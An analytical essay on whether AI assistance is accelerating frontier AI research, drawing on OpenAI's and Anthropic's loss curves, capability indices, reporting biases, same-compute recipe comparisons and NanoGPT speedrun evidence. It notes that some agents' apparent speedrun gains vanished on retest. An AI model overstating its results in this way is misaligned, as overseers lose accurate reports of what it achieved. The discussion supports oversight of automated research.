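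The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely fell for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out one internal model that OpenAI included in its chart. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

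The change is striking, but it does not give a residual. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date without giving training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against FLOP. Without compute figures, an analyst can estimate only the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Even that requires guessing E and p for OpenAI's code. The table shows the growth implied by each of METR's two rates over a full year, starting from a loss of 0.90:

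| Assumed floor, E | Assumed exponent, p | Effective compute growth at the old rate | Effective compute growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5× | 20× |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2× | 4.5× |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8× | 140× |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3× | 12× |

The 20× growth in the first row could come from five times the training compute and a fourfold gain in efficiency, or from 20 times the compute and no efficiency gain. In the third row, the efficiency gain would be 28× if compute grew fivefold and 2.8× if it grew fiftyfold. OpenAI could settle this by publishing each model's training compute relative to GPT-4, along with a scaling curve for the test text.

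The ratio of seven reflects unusually slow growth before the break as much as unusually fast growth after it. Before the break, effective compute grew by less than 2× a year under all four assumptions, although most estimates put the growth of algorithmic efficiency alone above that. OpenAI was evidently using its methods and chips to lower loss more slowly than the industry trend would suggest. One reason is that it chose to build smaller models and concentrate on the later phases of training, as it did with GPT-5.

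A research speedup is also too small to explain the break by itself. If compute growth was steady and the residual made up 51% of growth beforehand, as for the illustrative developer, a slope ratio of 7.1 requires a progress multiplier of 1 + 6.1/0.51, or about 13. METR's low estimate of a fourfold change would still require a multiplier of about 7. OpenAI's completion rates for research tasks imply an uplift of about 1.9 in October, and the progress multiplier should be lower. The split between compute and research may differ between loss and benchmark scores, but probably not by enough to explain the shortfall.

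Part of the break could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects such error explains the curve's whole shape, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little hidden text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact, but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer makes fewer tokens from the same code, loss per token would rise, hiding some of the progress before 2026. The old rate would then look too slow and the break too sharp, but the tokenizer change could not explain a large fall in loss two years later.

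Code may also be an unusual kind of text. Ord points out that recent models train on more of it, which would lower their loss on code faster than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and the results were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that the choice of code created the break, although OpenAI's models may have shifted towards code more than the open ones did. AI may also have written some of the hidden code, which could make it unusually easy for newer models to predict.

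### Two years of delayed research

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require help from AI, and criticises METR's post for omitting it. According to gw, it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI had meanwhile accumulated far more chips than its earlier training runs had used.

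On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the spare compute to scale up quickly a few times. gw infers from the labels in OpenAI's chart that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model for GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there would have been time for more than one if they overlapped. gw is not certain of this account but considers it "the null hypothesis to beat".

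The backlog could easily have been large enough to account for the loss OpenAI reported. Suppose efficiency improved threefold a year and available compute fivefold a year, and OpenAI used none of these gains for two years. Applying both at once would multiply effective compute by 9 × 25 = 225. With a loss floor of 0.5 and a scaling exponent of 0.1, loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.73, below the reported 0.76. The 225-fold figure is an upper estimate, because OpenAI scaled up in the meantime with GPT-4.5.

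Magic's history shows that efficiency can improve in bursts. Its third-generation recipe, from early 2026, was only 1.9 times as efficient as its second, from late 2024. The fourth, in July, was 11 times as efficient as the third, and the fifth, in September, was 24 times as efficient as the fourth. Magic's early attempts to scale up had repeatedly failed, so the company first made training stable and then combined tens of changes to architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Magic was catching up with larger rivals, but the sequence is much like the one gw proposes for OpenAI.

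The dates fit gw's account fairly well. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.3 Codex as released on 5 February, about a month before Spud. If the improvement began with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz reads the chart, OpenAI was using some of the research in its models before Spud. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall in loss happened later in the year.

AI assistance probably did not cause the first part of the fall. The research behind a February model mostly took place in 2025, and even in March OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI assistance more plausibly contributed to the later part, since agents were working more hours than people by June. But gw expects the spare compute to have had its effect then too.

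Training compute figures for each model could help separate the two explanations by showing how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. The losses of OpenAI's next few models would also help, because a backlog runs out. If OpenAI keeps increasing compute at a normal pace and loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, gw's account will become hard to defend.

OpenAI could provide the most direct evidence by training small models with its best recipe from each quarter since 2024, using the same amount of compute for each, and measuring their loss on the hidden code. If the recipes improved steadily while the released models did not, OpenAI had found improvements before it used them in a release. If the recipes started to improve much faster once agents took on a large share of the work, research sped up. Attributing that change to AI would still require dated records of who or what found each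 improvement.

### Why the ECI did not break as well

According to Techkoll, METR found no trend break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). This is surprising if lower loss makes models more capable.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect a large part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect the base model's loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that these scores are on Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 with the same loss, about 0.90. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1 and o3.

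Ivanov estimated how much growth in capability does not show up in pretraining loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so an analyst who looked only at loss would miss about half of its growth. Ivanov is unsure whether the same proportion applies to closed models.

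The loss-based test can therefore check only claims about pretraining. If AI helped a developer mainly with reinforcement learning, the developer's pretraining loss could stay on trend even though its research had sped up a great deal. The test also cannot replace subtracting compute's contribution from the ECI, because the two residuals reflect different work.

Reinforcement learning explains how the ECI could rise while loss was flat, but not why the ECI failed to accelerate when loss began to fall quickly. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by about 0.027 and the ECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of roughly 0.09 that METR's line shows between February and September 2026 would have added more than 30 points. The top ECI score among OpenAI's standard models rose only about 13 points between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One pair of models is weak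 evidence for a conversion rate, but the difference between 13 points and more than 30 is large.

In a note published on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason. Models differ in how much their answers improve when they can use more output tokens before finishing. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI let models use tokens flexibly, so both indices combine progress in using tokens with progress in lowering base-model loss, and the balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

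If this is right, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from models learning to use long chains of reasoning. In 2026, base models improved much faster while progress in using tokens presumably slowed. Total progress could then stay close to a straight line. But the two changes would have to offset each other closely, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI deliberately moved staff and computing power from one kind of work to the other.

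Such a transfer of resources could produce the break in loss without any increase in the total pace of research. General AI assistance, by contrast, should speed up work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which should bend the ECI upward. If METR's suggestion is right, benchmark scores at a small, fixed number of output tokens should accelerate in 2026 along with the loss. If they do not, the likelier explanations are that OpenAI's hidden code is unrepresentative or that the ECI understates recent gains.

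### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, covering models from the first Claude to the most capable system it uses internally. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This pattern fits gw's account, since a company without a backlog should show a smaller break, but it also fits a modest research speedup at both companies.

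The two companies test on different text, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. OpenAI has a sharp break in loss but none in the ECI. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer in its capability index than in its loss. If AI were speeding up every part of research at both companies, we would expect both measures to bend at each company. The difference suggests that what each company chooses to work on, and when it chooses to use its compute, have a large effect on either measure.

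Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The accompanying essay objects to using it as a limit on development. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Faisal reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies a minimum level of capability, but a high loss does not rule out a very capable model. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

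Kaplan expects that a limit would also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica describes another objection, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. For the residual test, this would recreate the situation gw describes, where improvements accumulate without appearing in any large model. The next training run would then show a sudden fall in loss even if research had continued at its usual pace. Anthropic already postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks in late November.

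Kaplan's essay also discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, well below outside estimates. This upper limit doesn't show how fast compute grew, so we still can't calculate a residual from Anthropic's loss. But it makes compute an even less likely explanation for the company's faster capability trend. If the roughly 150-fold growth needed to explain that trend had ended at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have started at about 7 × 10²³, only around twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

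## How reporting choices can bias the result, and which measurements would sharpen it

A developer can shift its residual without publishing false numbers, because it decides what to count, which tests to report and when to release its models. Investors may reward a large speedup and regulators may react to one, so the bias could run in either direction. A choice distorts the result most if it changes between the two periods, because a constant bias mostly cancels out. The table shows roughly how far four choices could move the apparent rise in the illustrative developer's residual, in ECI points a year. The residual itself is 6.7 points.

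| Choice | Makes a speedup look larger | Makes a speedup look smaller | Where outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute counted | Leave out reinforcement learning as it grows: +4 | Count all research compute: −5 | Spending, chip purchases, data-centre power |
| Benchmarks | Report only mathematics: +4 | Report only software engineering: −2 | Public benchmarks that others run |
| Releases | Release sooner after training: +1.7 to +3.3 | Release later: −1.7 to −3.3 | Hardly anywhere until a withheld model comes out |
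| Baseline | Start before reasoning models: +6 | Start after AI began to help: −3.4 | Public scores, which anyone can refit |

The first compute figure is based on Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes pretraining on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type. Both phases together took at least 2.7 times as much chip time as pretraining alone. If a developer's previous model had almost no reinforcement learning, reporting only pretraining would hide that increase, which is worth 4 × ln 2.7, or 4.0 points. The estimate is approximate because chips do not run equally efficiently in the two phases.

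Counting experiments, by contrast, lowers the residual. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Using the growth in research spending raises compute's contribution from −2.8 points (the earlier figure for a run half the size) to +2.4, which lowers the residual by about 5 points. But the final run is the better figure for this test, because experiments are part of the research whose results the residual should capture.

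The benchmark figures are the gaps between GPT-6 Astra's subject scores and its overall score. They rest on the assumption that the model from a year earlier scored the same in every subject. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect companies to publish strong results to help with marketing and recruiting, and warn that they may leave out weak ones. Training a model for the reported tests biases the results in a similar way and is harder to spot.

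The test plots capability against release dates, but the research happens earlier, so a change in the delay before release can distort measured growth. Suppose the illustrative developer shortens the delay between training and release from six months to three over a year. That year's releases then contain 15 months of progress, and capability seems to grow by 16.4 points instead of 13.1. If the analyst knows each model's compute, half of the extra 3.3 points is attributed to compute and the residual rises by 1.7. If the analyst assumes fivefold compute growth, the residual rises by the full 3.3 points.

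A baseline from before reasoning models adds 6 points a year to the apparent speedup, because the industry's growth rose from 8 to 14 points a year when those models arrived. A baseline that starts too late hides part of a speedup. If the progress multiplier is now 2 but was already 1.5 in the baseline period, the residual rises by 3.4 points instead of 6.7.

A one-off jump in the baseline period can also hide a later speedup by raising the baseline rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that an acceleration in METR's measure came from reinforcement learning quickly catching up with the scale of pretraining, which might advance the trend once, by less than a year. A jump worth half a year of progress in the middle of a two-year baseline would raise the baseline rate by 4.9 points a year.

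These biases can add up. A developer that left out reinforcement learning and reported only mathematics could raise its residual by 8 points a year, more than doubling its research pace would. The best protection is to agree on the definitions, the tests, the baseline and the result that would require action before anyone sees the data. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of productivity and AI use, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level of these measures that would trigger limits.

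### Comparing recipes at the same compute

A developer can also measure its research progress by training models with an older recipe and the current one at several scales, then reporting how much compute the current recipe saves. This avoids having to subtract the gains that compute explains. Reflection AI and Magic already make such comparisons to decide which changes to keep, so other developers may also have much of this data.

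Reflection AI trains its baseline recipe at sizes from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and fits a scaling law to the losses. It uses that law to calculate how much compute the baseline would need to match a new recipe's loss, then divides the result by the compute the new recipe used. It treats differences below 5% as noise.

The small runs have to resemble the final one in how often they repeat data. Beam's training went through its code data 2.3 times on average, whereas a small model trained on less text would go through most of the dataset only once. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the dataset along with the model. Without this correction, a strict filter that leaves very little text could look better in small tests than in the final run, where the text has to be repeated many times.

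This method could bring the detection limit well below an outsider's, which is about 10 ECI points a year. Suppose a developer compares its recipes from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the estimated efficiency of each has a standard error of 5%. The change in the growth rate is the second year's gain minus the first year's. An error in the 2025 estimate affects both gains, so the standard error of the change is 5% × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 12%. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable change of 34%, equivalent to 1.4 ECI points a year. That is low enough to detect the 2-point rise that Anthropic's April figures imply. With a standard error of 20% per recipe, the limit would still be only 5.5 points.

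The developer can still influence the result by training the old recipe badly or choosing a favourable test text, even though the comparison does not need k or an estimate of how fast the developer's compute grew. An evaluator should therefore choose the text and check that the old recipe reaches its original loss. Magic tests 167 subject areas, including some it gave low priority, such as local news. It also writes new knowledge tests for each generation of models so that its staff cannot tune a recipe to them. Training each recipe on both the old and the new data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes, would separate gains from data from gains from model design.

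Small comparisons can miss effects that appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute saving as a function of compute, so any single multiplier is valid only at one scale. Reflection AI's largest test model had 6 billion active parameters, while its final model, Beam, has 23 billion. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, the final run used about 15 times as much compute as the largest test. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve big ones, so it tests training recipes at a tenth of its full scale every few weeks.

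A full-scale comparison may be impossible at the frontier. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress between two models by how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. For the illustrative developer, a year-old recipe would need 5.3 times the compute used to train its latest model, so the comparison could require a larger training run than any so far. Testing the old recipe at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the final run's compute would take only about 11% as much compute as that run.

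Matching models on pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. One of Magic's models had a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro on worked solutions to math problems. After a short run of reinforcement learning, it solved 31% of a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's finished model, which presumably had far more reinforcement learning, solved 65%. A developer could therefore game a loss-based measure by shifting effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a risk related to Kaplan's warning about limits on loss.

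Researchers can match compute in reinforcement learning too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three ways of dividing the same budget. The model solved 51.3% of the test problems with the best division and 47.3% and 42.9% with the other two, a gap equivalent to a compute saving of 1.4× to 1.7×. The reported error of about 1.4 percentage points corresponds to roughly 10% in compute, which is precise enough to be useful. Comparing recipes across years is harder, because an older recipe may have had no comparable reinforcement learning phase.

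Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report compute efficiency, and think companies could start with incomplete estimates from existing training runs. They expect leading companies to be more willing to publish the figure than companies that lag behind, and suggest an industry-wide average as a less sensitive alternative. An average would help track the field but could not be used to test one developer's claim. Even a company's own figure would show how much compute it had saved but not whether AI had found the savings.

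### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that records both the savings in training time and who found them. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest training time wins. Because the target and hardware stay the same, each record measures an improvement in methods, with no need to subtract gains from extra compute.

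In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, which is over half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Adaptations of existing ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

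Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, always together with a human. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as newly invented. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas, and that these four look much like recent human contributions.

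METR notes several limits of this evidence. The agents may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data, and the record leaves out failed attempts. The models are tiny by frontier standards, and pretraining is only one part of AI research. It is also unknown how much people guided the agents or how much computing power the agents used.

Whether a report counts failed attempts can greatly affect the result. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR also ran agents on the contest and found that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when it retested their solutions. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, on budgets of up to $10,000 per run.

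Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published results from a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

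Prime Intellect published the logs of all 153 attempts, so outsiders can see the failures too. None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method. The gains were much larger than in METR's runs, probably because METR's agents started with code that people had already optimised heavily. Cutting off internet access does not remove what the models learned in training.

Progress on the speedrun had not clearly accelerated by August. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five records credited to AI and found no clear change of slope in the speedrun or in six other series of public optimisation results. Speedrun progress did become more regular after September 2025, and METR thinks contributors might have used AI without saying so.

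This is only weak evidence against a speedup at Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers may keep their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with frontier AI development, so its own staff may get more help than the contestants. The contest also uses fixed data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, with data and model size held constant, methods at this scale have improved by about 1.6× a year since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 28% of the illustrative developer's 5.3× a year.

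### The minimum data an outside evaluator needs

To test a developer's claim with capability scores, an outside evaluator needs at least the following for both periods:

- the training compute of each model, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and any teacher model;
- scores for unreleased models as well as released ones, on the same tests and with the same limit on output tokens;
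- the dates on which training began and ended, as well as the release date.

The test uses only the growth in compute, so developers can report compute relative to an earlier model, which reveals less to competitors. Exact figures for both periods would lower the detection limit from about 10 points a year to 5.4, which is low enough to detect a doubling of the residual.

Including scores for unreleased models prevents a developer from shaping the trend by choosing which models to release. It also adds data, and access to Anthropic's unreleased models helped METR distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. If unreleased models doubled the number of scored models and the errors were independent, the limit would fall further, to about 4.1 points.

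Training dates remove the bias from changing release delays. They also show which AI tools the staff could have used while developing each model.
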